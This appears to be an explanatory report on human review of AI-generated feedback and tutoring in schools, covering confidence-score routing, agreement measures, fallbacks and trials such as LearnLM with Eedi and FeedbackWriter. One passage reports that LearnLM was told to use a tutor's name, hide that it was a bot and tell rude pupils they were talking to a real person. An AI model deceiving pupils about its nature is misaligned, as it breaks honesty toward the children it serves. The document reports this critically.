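# Human oversight of AI feedback in schools: review by teachers and parents, confidence scores and fallback

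## What human oversight of AI feedback involves

Human oversight of AI feedback means that a person can catch mistakes when software marks a pupil's work, comments on it or tutors the pupil directly. This is usually called "human-in-the-loop": a person can check, change or stop an AI output before or after it takes effect. The outputs mostly come from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which produce fluent text whether or not it is right. In 2024, 37% of lower secondary teachers used AI for their job, according to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Schools and families have tried human oversight in settings ranging from supervised AI tutoring to state exams.

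### One comment, from draft to pupil

In an invented example, a 13-year-old hands in an essay arguing that school should start an hour later. Her second paragraph describes a survey of how long her classmates sleep, and her third builds on it. The AI drafts a comment on the third paragraph: "You claim that pupils are tired but give no evidence. Add a source." The comment is polite, specific and like many that teachers write, but it is wrong because the evidence is in the second paragraph.

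In review before release, a teacher must approve, edit or reject the AI's draft before the pupil sees it. Tutoria, a feedback platform that connects to Moodle and Google Classroom, works this way. The teacher first tags the pupil's answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the AI uses that tag to write its draft. CoGrader, a marking tool, doesn't let teachers export marks and comments to Google Classroom until they click an approval button, as its co-founder Gabriel Adamante explained in Getting Smart's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Buzzword*. However, clicking the button doesn't prove that the teacher has read the essay.

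In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) examined 1,349 feedback drafts from Tutoria and the final versions that 117 teachers sent, in settings that included Brazilian high-school chemistry and university computing. Teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unaltered, so most of the feedback students received was the model's own text. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a draft. These figures don't show that teachers were careless, because the study did not measure how many drafts needed correcting. The average teacher also saw only 11.5 drafts, so some of those who never edited may have seen only acceptable ones.

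Reviewers may show over-reliance (also called automation bias), the tendency to accept an AI output they would have rejected after checking it properly. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop*, which draws on a pilot in British colleges and universities, describes educators whose judgement of the work was swayed by the AI's draft. It also describes the reasoning behind minimal checking, which is that there seems little point in using the AI if a thorough check takes as long as marking. One remedy from the pilot is for educators to read the work and make notes before seeing the AI's feedback. This order matters in the invented case because a teacher who starts from the comment looks at paragraph three, finds no evidence in it, and approves the comment, whereas one who has already read the essay remembers the sleep survey.

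Routing saves effort by using a rule to send only some outputs to a person, while the rest go through without review. The rule usually relies on a confidence score, so a comment about missing evidence, for example, reaches the teacher only if its score is low, which isn't guaranteed.

In the last arrangement, review after release, the pupil gets the output at once and a person can inspect or correct it later. This suits a chatbot that has to answer in seconds, but the pupil may act on bad feedback, such as advice to cut a good paragraph, before a teacher opens the log.

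### Why a wrong mark is easier to catch than a misleading comment

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) list dozens of uses of AI in schools, including marking short answers, suggesting feedback on writing, tutoring a pupil step by step and producing learning material at different levels. Depending on the use, a checker reviews a mark, a written comment, a tutor's message or a piece of learning material.

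A mark is a single value on a known scale, so a second person can check it by marking the same essay without seeing the first mark and then comparing the two. The pupil also has a motive to complain about a mark that seems too low. Comments can't be checked by comparison, because two good teachers would write different comments on the same essay.

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, examined 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a university mock exam in statistics and found errors in 167 of them, or 7%, even though the model had the lecturers' correct solutions. The model was GPT-4, which has long been superseded, so the rate is dated. Some errors were glaring, as in ten cases where students correctly answered 0.3021 euros and were told they were wrong because the answer was 30 cents. Others were hard to see, as in thirty pieces of feedback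 that mistook a yes-or-no variable, whether a household had children, for the number of children and confidently explained the result on that basis. Students will probably notice when a right answer is marked wrong, but they may simply learn a faulty explanation. The researchers inferred this last point from the texts and did not test what students noticed.

Two experiments tested whether people notice AI errors, with very different results. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four AI solutions to physics problems, each with a definite answer and a brief reason, and asked whether each was correct. The students rejected the two wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgements. They also rejected the two correct ones in 16 of 76, so some of their vigilance was general suspicion. Li,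 Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied 177 college students and other adults who were learning introductory statistics from a chatbot rather than grading it. The researchers planted factual errors in the chatbot's replies and gave participants an online textbook, a search engine and a small cash bonus for reporting problems. Participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who met errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those who did not.

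The comparison is imperfect because the tasks and participants differed. But the gap is large, and a simple reason may be that people check a definite answer when asked to but mostly do not check an explanation they are trying to learn from. None of the participants were schoolchildren, and there is little reason to expect a 13-year-old to do better.

Comments are hard to check, even when checking is the only task. The quality check in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) passed only 88% of human-written comments. Some of the rejected comments were valid, but this was clear only from the full essay, not the selected excerpt. A check that sees only the excerpt also lets through the comment that wrongly says evidence is missing. Secondary teachers in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) often disregarded or adjusted the AI's scores but valued its comments as a first draft, although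 18% called the feedback incorrect or misleading. The comments may have been better than the scores, or faults in a score may be easier to see. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The time available for checking also varies. A teacher can check a generated worksheet once, the evening before the lesson, although any error they miss reaches the whole class. An AI tutor's message goes to one pupil in the middle of a conversation, so whoever checks it has only seconds and needs to know what was said earlier.

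### Who reviews, and what they know

A reviewer can draw on knowledge of the rubric (the written criteria for awarding marks), the subject and the child. A class teacher usually has all three but little time, with perhaps thirty essays to review in an evening. An exam marker knows the rubric best and typically sees an anonymous script, which is enough for checking a mark but not for judging whether a comment will discourage a particular pupil. A tutor knows the subject and can read the conversation so far, but may have only just met the pupil.

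Parents know what their child finds frightening or babyish, and often what she was stuck on last week, so they are good judges of whether material suits her. But many know neither the rubric nor the subject. When judging whether a chemistry explanation is right, a parent who has forgotten the chemistry is in much the same position as the learners in the Stevens study. Some of those learners saw no need to check a reply unless it conflicted with what they already believed, an approach that fails when they know little about the subject.

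### Confidence scores and measures of agreement

A confidence score is a number meant to show how likely an AI output is to be right. If the score falls below a set threshold, the system sends the output to a person for review. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system accepts without human review. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and gives people more to read.

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are right. Calibration isn't enough for routing, because a useful score also has to rank wrong outputs below right ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, point out that a score can be perfectly calibrated and carry no information. If a model gets 81% of answers right and attaches "81%" to every one of them, no threshold can separate the good answers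 from the bad. In their tests, which used general question answering rather than schoolwork, a model's stated confidence was fairly well calibrated but took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers.

For marks, "right" usually means that the AI agrees with a human marker. Exact agreement is the share of answers to which two markers give the same mark. It treats a near miss and a wild one alike, so researchers often add quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalises large differences more than small ones. *DSBench* (2024) gives the standard formula:

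QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

N is the number of possible marks, and Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got mark i from the first marker and mark j from the second. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated but each marker still gave the same number of 1s, 2s and so on. A QWK of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. The term (N − 1)² is on the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels, so each disagreement is weighted by the squared gap between the two marks.

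An invented example shows the effect. A human and an AI each mark the same ten essays from 1 to 3, and each gives three 1s, four 2s and three 3s. They agree on eight essays. In the first case, the AI gives a 2 to one essay that the human marked 1, and a 1 to another that the human marked 2. The squared gaps add up to 1 + 1 = 2. By chance, each of the four possible one-mark mismatches would occur 3 × 4 / 10 = 1.2 times on average, and each of the two possible two-mark mismatches 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 times. The expected total of squared gaps is therefore 4 × 1.2 × 1 + 2 × 0.9 × 4 = 12, and QWK is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83. In the second case, the two disagreements are a 1 against a 3 and a 3 against a 1. The squared gaps add up to 8, so QWK drops to about 0.33, although exact agreement is still 80%.

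Automated scoring can also have the same QWK on two sets of essays but different rates of exact agreement. In *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024), QWK was 0.721 on two sets, but exact agreement was 65% on the set marked from 2 to 12 and 29% on the set marked from 2 to 24. A parent can therefore learn very little from QWK alone about whether a child got the right mark. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) also notes that QWK's quadratic penalty is fixed and may not reflect what the rubric treats as important. Neither QWK nor exact agreement applies to comments, because comments have no scale.

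### How many mistakes still get through

One sum governs every design that routes outputs:

Remaining error = (share accepted × error rate among accepted) + (share reviewed × error rate left after review)

In a hypothetical example, an AI writes 1,000 comments, and 100 of them are wrong. The system sends 200 comments to teachers, including 60 of the wrong ones. Teachers correct 48 of those 60 and miss 12. The other 800 comments, 40 of them wrong, go straight to pupils.

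| | Share of comments | Error rate when they reach pupils | Wrong comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 80% | 5% | 40 |
| Reviewed | 20% | 6% | 12 |
| All | 100% | 5.2% | 52 |

So 52 wrong comments still reach pupils. Even perfect teachers would reduce that only to 40, because those 40 are among the comments nobody reviews. If the score were no better than picking 200 comments at random, teachers would see about 20 wrong ones, and at the same 80% catch rate, 84 would still reach pupils. Reviewing all 1,000 comments at that rate would leave 20. But teachers with five times as much to read might well catch only half of the wrong comments, leaving 50, which is nearly the same as with routing and takes far more work. The second term can also grow when reviewers "correct" comments that were right, as the suspicious engineering students might have done.

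In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), a language model graded short answers to science questions as correct or incorrect, and 70.4% of its grades were right. When the researchers set aside the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the remaining 60% rose to about 90%. The wrong grades left in that 60% amount to about 6% of all answers (0.6 × 0.1). By subtraction, about 59% of the set-aside grades were wrong, so low confidence did pick out grades that were more likely to be wrong. The final error rate depends on the people who review the set-aside grades. If they correct every error, about 6% of all grades stay wrong; if they correct half, about 18% do.

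### When the output is not good enough

A fallback is what the pupil gets when the AI output is withheld or the system is unavailable. The simplest fallback is to tell the pupil that the output has been withheld. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) argues similarly that a system should indicate when it cannot determine whether a solution is correct. The drawback is that a pupil who asked for help gets none.

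Another option is for the system to regenerate the model's output. This can correct a random error but not one the model makes consistently. Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, 20 multiple-choice mechanics questions 100 times each. On two of the questions, it chose the same wrong option all 100 times.

Pre-written material, such as a hint or worked example that a teacher has already checked, is safer, but it cannot respond to what a particular pupil has written. Handing over to a person allows a specific response, but only if someone is free, which is unlikely at nine in the evening. When the whole service is down, it cannot regenerate feedback, and any pre-written hints stored on the same server are also unavailable.

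Marks can also be rescored, which means marked a second time after the result has gone out, but only if someone questions the result. Pupils and parents do query marks, but a pupil who reads that her essay lacks evidence is more likely to look for a source than to question the comment.

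## A tutor approves every message: the LearnLM trial in UK classrooms

In 2025 Google and Eedi, a company whose maths platform is used in hundreds of UK secondary schools, tested human review of an AI's messages in live tutoring. The AI was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model with extra training for teaching. One of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved, edited or replaced each message before a pupil saw it. Kevin McKee of Google and Bibi Groot of Eedi led the trial, and their team published the results that December in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Both companies stand to gain from good results, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is long out of date.

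The trial ran for seven weeks in five schools, where 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 used Eedi for about an hour of maths a week. The researchers first randomly assigned 91 pupils to get pre-written hints after a mistake and 74 to get live tutoring by text chat. Each time one of the 74 entered a tutoring session, the platform chose at random whether the tutor would write the messages alone or supervise LearnLM. The same pupil could have a human tutor for one question and LearnLM for the next, and the screen looked identical. The researchers had told pupils beforehand that tutors might use AI.

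### From a wrong answer to a checked message

Every Eedi question has one right answer and three wrong ones, each of which points to a particular misconception. When a pupil in the tutoring group picked a wrong answer, the platform alerted the tutors on standby and one of them opened a chat. In a supervised session, the platform sent LearnLM the question, the pupil's answer, an explanation of the likely misconception, and instructions to ask one short question at a time and never reveal the answer. LearnLM's draft then went to the tutor.

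In one of these chats, a pupil had changed their answer for the chance of it *not* snowing to option C, which was 0.5. LearnLM's draft reply gave option C as 0.3 and included a question about whether the pupil meant that snow and no snow were equally likely. The pupil would have been puzzled by a number they hadn't chosen. The tutor rewrote the draft before the pupil saw it, correcting the number, pointing out that the chance of snow wasn't a half, and asking what the two chances had to add up to.

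After a chat, the platform showed the pupil the original question again. Pupils who answered it incorrectly a second time got a new question on the same topic and had two attempts at it.

### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) without edits and edited or rewrote the other 926. The share sent unedited is close to the 77.8% that Borchers and colleagues found on Tutoria, where no pupil was waiting. The trial's headline figure of 76.4% also counts drafts in which the tutor changed only one or two characters, nearly always to delete or swap an emoji.

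The share of edits that were minor depends on how "minor" is defined. About 18% changed ten characters or fewer, and the median edit changed 59 characters, or a few words. Craig Barton of Eedi, in its *AI in Education #7*, describes roughly half of the edits as small tweaks, such as replacing "nearly" with "not quite" or trimming three sentences to two.

Tutors most often edited messages for pacing (44.3% of edits). LearnLM had instructions to question rather than explain, and it kept questioning pupils who had already got the point and wanted to leave. In one case, it asked a pupil who had found the right answer to explain in their own words why it was right, and the tutor replaced the request with a one-line explanation. Another 33.6% of edits clarified the facts or context, and 19.5% changed the tone. One tutor thought the emojis seemed fake. Another liked to greet pupils she had helped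 before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

After the trial, tutors reviewed the edits for harmful or false content in the original drafts. They found nothing harmful, but they did find five factual errors. One draft got a highest common factor wrong, one contained stray Chinese characters, and one asked for three numbers when there were two. Another misquoted the pupil's choice as "Certain" when it was "Impossible", and the fifth was the snow message. Tutors had corrected all five drafts before pupils saw the messages.

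McKee, Groot and their team give this as an error rate of 0.1%, or five in 3,617. But the search covered only the 926 drafts that a tutor had changed. If a tutor overlooked an error, perhaps through over-reliance on the AI, it went out among the 2,691 unaltered messages. The count of five therefore leaves out any errors that tutors missed. If 1% of the unaltered messages were wrong, 27 false messages would have reached pupils with a tutor's approval, and the audit would still have found five errors. A quick check would be to have a new reader go through 300 unaltered messages picked at random. If the reader found no errors, that would put the error rate in unaltered messages below about 1% with 95% confidence.

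The count also leaves out drafts that were true but confusing. Tutors made 33.6% of their edits for clarity, or about 311 messages. One of these drafts asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the tutor asked instead how many students were in the class.

### What pupils learned

The team measured success at three points: the second try at the original question, any later question on the same topic, and the first question on the next topic. The table shows the estimated success rates, adjusted for pupils' earlier performance. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which each have a 95% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

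| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, second try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Any later question on the topic, including that retry | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Pupils did about equally well on the original topic with supervised LearnLM as with a human tutor alone. But on the next topic, they did 5.5 percentage points better after a LearnLM session. The interval for that difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so human tutors could still be slightly better. The researchers estimate a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM has a real advantage.

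Even that may overstate how certain the result is. The 971 tutoring sessions came from only 74 pupils, about 13 each. The analysis adjusts for how well each pupil did before the trial, but the team describes no other adjustment for similarities between sessions with the same pupil. The next-topic comparison also includes only pupils who went on to the next topic the same day, which they did after 70% of LearnLM sessions and 75% of human ones. If the pupils who stopped after a LearnLM session were the ones who had lost patience with it, the comparison overstates LearnLM's advantage.

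Groot does have a plausible working explanation for a real effect, though, as Barton reports it: experienced tutors diagnosed the misconception and fixed it as fast as they could, whereas LearnLM made pupils work out where they had gone wrong. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new teaching ideas from its drafts. Since the same tutors also taught alone, they may have used some of what they learned in the human-only sessions, which would have narrowed the gap.

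*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) summarises another trial, a large experiment by Wang and colleagues in which human tutors received real-time suggestions from a language model. Students' chances of mastering a skill rose by 4 percentage points on average, and by more when the tutor was inexperienced or less effective.

### What a pupil loses with a pre-written hint

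The hint group shows roughly what happens if live tutoring stops and the pupil gets a hint, the simplest fallback. In the trial, a pupil who cancelled a chat immediately got a hint instead.

In a class of 30 where every pupil gets one question wrong, the trial's estimates imply that about eight more pupils would fail the second try if hints replaced supervised LearnLM. That gap may partly reflect chats that led pupils to the answer, and most pupils with hints answered correctly after more attempts. By the end of the topic, the difference would be between two and three pupils. On the first question of the next topic, where nobody has had help, it would be about three (10.1 percentage points, with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4). If hints replaced a human tutor working alone, the loss on the next topic would be one or two pupils, with an interval that barely includes zero.

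These figures could overstate or understate how much learning pupils lose when the fallback is a hint. The hint results include the cancelled chats, and pupils who cancel may be less patient and learn less whatever help they get, which would make the loss look larger than it is. But Eedi's hints are unusually good for this purpose because each addresses the misconception behind the exact wrong answer the pupil chose. Pupils would probably lose more at a school that fell back to a generic "check your working".

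A school without such a library could have an AI write the hints in advance and a person check each one once, instead of during every chat. In a study that Vanacore and colleagues describe, experts reviewed hints from GPT-3.5, a very old model, and rejected 25% to 47% of them, depending on the topic. In another, GPT-4 checked its own hints and rejected 14%, and human reviewers then found no further errors. Students did as well with AI-written hints as with human-written ones.

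### What would happen without the supervisor

No group in the trial received LearnLM's drafts without tutor review, so the LearnLM results reflect the work of both the model and the tutor and can't show how the model would perform alone.

Most pupils in supervised sessions probably read something that a tutor had altered. The acceptance rate makes the tutor's part look smaller because it counts individual messages, not whole conversations. A typical supervised session had about eight turns. If each turn involved one draft and edits fell at random, tutors would have changed nothing in only about 9% of sessions (0.744 to the power of 8). With four drafts per session, the figure would be 31%. The real share of unedited sessions may be higher, since Barton says the larger edits tended to come at the end of chats, and some tutors probably edited more than others.

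It is unclear whether the tutors' edits helped pupils learn. An edit that let a bored pupil go may have kept him willing to try the next question, or it may have cut short the questioning that seems to have made LearnLM effective. Vanacore and colleagues take the edits as a sign that even a model trained for teaching may not reliably judge what a pupil needs without human oversight. That seems fair, but the evidence is tutors' judgements of the drafts, not results from pupils who read them unedited.

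LearnLM's instructions were to use a tutor's name and not to reveal that it was a bot. They included a stock reply telling rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. That claim is arguably half true while a tutor approves every message, but removing the tutor would make it false.

Supervision was also easier because the subject was maths. A maths teacher can quickly check a short message about a multiple-choice question, because there is one right answer and the pupil's mistake is already known. McKee, Groot and their team acknowledge that the results provide little evidence about subjects such as history or literature, which involve more interpretation.

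### How many tutors it takes

Tutors switched between supervising and teaching alone within the same lesson, so the trial could not cleanly measure their workload. The team later ran a simulation in which six tutors did their usual job and six others played pupils. Those playing pupils started a new chat every minute until the tutor pressed a help button or left a chat idle for more than a minute.

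| | Human tutor alone | Supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Simultaneous chats at the limit | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

The hourly figure is 60 minutes divided by the session length, multiplied by the number of simultaneous chats. Supervising tutors handled 52% more simultaneous chats, but each session took 31% longer, so they completed only 16% more sessions per hour. If ten pupils were stuck at once, the school would need three supervising tutors, compared with five tutors working alone.

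The simulation probably overstates how many sessions a tutor could handle under both arrangements. It counts chats at the point where the tutor could no longer cope, a pace nobody could keep up for an hour, and it leaves out the time tutors spend waiting for a pupil to make a mistake. At 41 sessions an hour, a tutor has about 87 seconds per session. With eight drafts in a session, that leaves 11 seconds to read the pupil's reply, read the draft and decide whether to send it. In that time a tutor may notice that a pupil is fed up, but is more likely to miss a plausible slip such as 0.3 for 0.5.

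Nearly all of the cost of supervised tutoring is the tutor's pay. The team assumed a rate of £35.29 an hour, while the AI cost about a third of a penny per session, less than half of one percent of the total. Compared with hints, which cost almost nothing once written, supervised tutoring costs roughly £8.50 for each additional pupil who gets the next topic's first question right. Having a tutor review every message is slightly cheaper than ordinary tutoring but still far too expensive to offer every pupil who makes a mistake.

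According to Barton, Eedi is moving from reviewing every message towards a system in which the AI runs on its own and alerts a human moderator when a chat goes off track. This form of routing depends on the alert picking out the right chats. A rude or distressed pupil should be fairly easy to detect. The snow message would be harder, because the wrong number was the only unusual thing in the chat. It would also be harder to detect a chat in which the AI asks one question too many and the pupil politely answers it.

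### Trials since 2025

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in spring 2026. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) registered it with a planned 1,200 pupils, and Eedi's *Launched* later reported 1,525, in ten UK schools over 12 weeks. Each pupil stays in one of four groups: pre-recorded videos and practice questions, a human tutor, supervised AI, or supervised AI with information about the pupil's past performance. The main outcome is a separate standardised test, STAR Maths. These changes fix two weaknesses of the earlier design, which mixed human and AI sessions for the same pupil and measured transfer with a single question. But a tutor again reviews every message in both AI groups, so the trial won't show what happens without review.

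Eedi expected results by September 2026 but does not appear to have published them by early December. Twelve weeks may be too short for an effect to show. Barton reports that an earlier two-year trial of the Eedi platform, with 3,448 pupils, found no clear difference from other schools after six months and a benefit only after a year.

A trial that began in September 2026 comes closer to working without review. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study of about 15,000 pupils in 28 UK schools, in which Eedi's AI tutor opens a dialogue after a wrong answer and a human tutor joins when the pupil asks for help. It describes no review of individual messages. If there is none, a person steps in only after the pupil notices that something is wrong, which learners often failed to do in the chatbot experiment by Li and colleagues. The comparison group has ordinary lessons without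 Eedi, so the trial can't measure what a supervising tutor would add.

In a smaller experiment, Ennion and McLellan compared an AI tutor directly with human tutors. They gave students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college hard maths questions and help from either a human tutor, an AI tutor or an internet search, according to Downes's *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* (2026). The AI tutor came from Khan Academy, a non-profit education organisation, and like the human tutors it gave hints rather than answers. Xinhua's *AI does worse than teachers at helping students master hard problems* (2026, in Chinese) reports that it may have helped students keep trying, but did less than human tutors to help them master the problems or to reduce their stress. LearnLM compared more favourably with human tutors. Its supervisors could explain the difference,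 but so could its younger students, easier questions or different AI.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces a 2027 trial that should provide the next evidence on pupils using AI without a tutor. In up to 51 English schools, 13- and 14-year-olds will use Gemini's Guided Learning mode for maths homework over six weeks and then sit a test in class.

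## Teaching assistants edit AI comments on essays: the FeedbackWriter trial

The maths tutors who checked LearnLM's messages had only a few seconds, but they could compare the messages with a right answer. Someone commenting on an essay has more time but less certainty. Some of the best evidence on reviewing AI suggestions for essay comments comes from a university, not a school. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that University of Michigan researchers ran between January and April 2025 in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The trial compared comments that the assistants wrote with and without AI suggestions.

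The AI suggestions came from FeedbackWriter, a program the researchers built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. Students wrote two essays, and for each they wrote a first draft, received comments from their assistant and then wrote a final draft. For the first essay, the researchers randomly chose which assistants would see AI suggestions, and for the second they swapped the groups. Assistants without AI suggestions had the same screen layout, rubric and bank of comments from earlier years.

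### From rubric item to comment

The rubric for an essay had about 35 items, each a point the student had to show, for example that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. For each item, FeedbackWriter highlights the sentences that seem to address it, then marks the item "met" or "missing" with a coloured checkbox. It also drafts a comment, giving praise if the item is met and asking a guiding question if it is missing. A student who had discussed only buyers might get "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" A ready-made comment from the bank appears next to the AI's.

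The teaching assistant can insert either comment, edit it, ask for a new one, or ignore both and write their own. The box for the final comment starts empty, so an assistant who does nothing sends no comment. In a tool that fills the box in advance, doing nothing would send the AI's text. The checkbox, however, is already filled in with the AI's judgement, which stands unless the assistant changes it. The assistants used these judgements when they scored the essays.

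Checking takes little effort because the teaching assistant makes one small decision at a time and can jump from a comment to the relevant sentences with a click. The highlights help less when the AI has overlooked a passage, such as the sleep survey in the invented essay about school starting times, because that passage would not be highlighted.

The AI also tended to be too strict, and assistants found it easy to overturn a "missing" when the student had made the point. A wrong "met" was more dangerous, and one assistant said that in such a case "I might skip over something".

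The trial relied on an unusually detailed rubric. The researchers and two instructors refined the system over two semesters, partly by rewriting rubric items that the AI could misread. For example, they replaced "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" with an instruction to explain why a particular economic loss exists and to mention that it is large. A teacher who sets a new essay every fortnight could hardly do this much preparation for each one.

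### Better revisions in the same amount of time

| | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, first draft | 47% | 50% |
| Average score, final draft | 69% | 67% |
| Average score, quiz after the final draft | 59% | 56% |
| Comments per first draft, essay 1 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Comments per first draft, essay 2 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |

Lu and colleagues estimate that AI suggestions raised final draft scores by 5 percentage points, or about two extra rubric items, after adjusting for first drafts and for differences between students and between assistants. They describe this as roughly equivalent to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile, which seems generous. Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a 5-point gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to only about the 60th. The 70th-percentile figure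 probably comes from comparing the gain with the smaller variation that remains after the adjustments.

Another problem is that the same GPT-4o system that picked out missing items for the assistants also scored the final drafts. Where it was wrong about what an item required, a student could gain marks by following its comment without improving the essay. The researchers used AI scores because the assistants' own marks varied a lot. As a check, an expert marked 60 essays and agreed with the AI on 84.6% of 2,100 judgements. The scores are therefore reasonable overall, but there could still be errors that favoured the AI group, and the researchers say future work should repeat the comparison with human scores.

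Quiz scores, marked by people who didn't know which group each student was in, showed no significant difference between the groups. The analysis adjusted for the quality of the final draft, so it would have hidden any learning that came from writing a better revision. Without that adjustment, the gap was still only 3 points. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* suggests that AI can help "improve learning outcomes", which is a stronger claim than the quiz results support.

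Assistants spent about as long on each essay with the AI as without it. A calculation in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) helps to explain why. A lecturer who writes 200 words on each of fifty 1,500-word essays reads 75,000 words and writes 10,000. An AI that drafts comments can take over only the writing, and the lecturer then has to read the drafts too. Writing is slower than reading, so the AI could save more time than the word counts suggest, but the Michigan assistants seem to have used that time to give more feedback.

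In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a machine learning course at Princeton University with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. The teaching assistants could choose whether to comment. When they saw an AI draft, they were 10.8 percentage points more likely to do so, and they spent about 11 seconds longer on feedback per answer. Students did not rate these comments as more or less useful than those written without a draft.

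### What 88% agreement means

The assistants changed 11.3% of the AI's rubric judgements but used far fewer of its comments. FeedbackWriter drafted a comment for every rubric item, nearly 25,000 in all, and assistants inserted 3,141 of them, or about 13%. These made up about half of the assistants' 6,121 comments, and another 1,348 came from the bank. Assistants edited only 806 of the comments they inserted from either source, so about 82% went out unchanged, compared with 74% of LearnLM's messages.

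The 88.7% could mean that the AI was usually right or that assistants deferred to it. The logs can't show which, because an untouched checkbox looks the same whether or not the assistant read the passage. In interviews, assistants said they formed their own view before looking at the AI's, but the AI's view was on the screen from the start, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Assistants who used the AI also scored more consistently than those who didn't. This could be because they applied the rubric better or because they all relied on the same AI. Some of the AI's influence was welcome, since assistants said it caught mistakes they had missed.

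By the expert's marking, the AI was wrong on 15.4% of its judgements, but the assistants changed only 11.3%. Even if every change corrected an error, about 4% of judgements stayed wrong, more than one per essay. On these figures, the assistants caught at most 73% of the AI's errors (11.3 / 15.4). The estimate is shaky because it depends on one expert, who may have been stricter than the assistants, and on a sample of 60 essays.

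Assistants also reversed far fewer of the AI's judgements on the second assignment, about 0.7 per essay compared with 4.6 on the first. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a clearer rubric for the second assignment. Growing complacency probably doesn't explain the drop, because the swap meant that different assistants were using the AI by then, though the second group may simply have trusted it more.

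Agreement isn't high in every subject. *When LLMs Help* (2026) reports that a language model and teaching assistants disagreed substantially over grades in a university course based on mathematical proofs.

### When the suggested mark is deliberately wrong

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether reviewers defer to a suggested mark by giving 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece one that was wrong. Each teacher saw one piece of work in their own subject, a checklist showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers told half the teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague and half that it came from an AI, then asked them all for their own mark.

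| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points from the fair mark, and one who followed the checklist would match it. When the mark they were given was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought it came from an AI. The estimated difference was 22%, or 0.3 points, after adjusting for teachers' subject, region and other characteristics, and about 14%, or 0.2 points, without adjustment. For marks that were too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

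The size of the teachers' errors matters more than the label. Their marks were between 1.4 and 1.9 points away from the fair mark on average, even though the right answer was practically spelled out, and even when they thought the mistake was a colleague's. The suggested 5 may have pulled their marks towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The strength of this effect is unknown, because every teacher saw a suggested mark. The main result is also an average distance from the fair mark, so it doesn't show what share of errors teachers caught.

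On average, teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all, but this did little to stop them from accepting its harsh marks. As Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although some of the differences between groups are uncertain.

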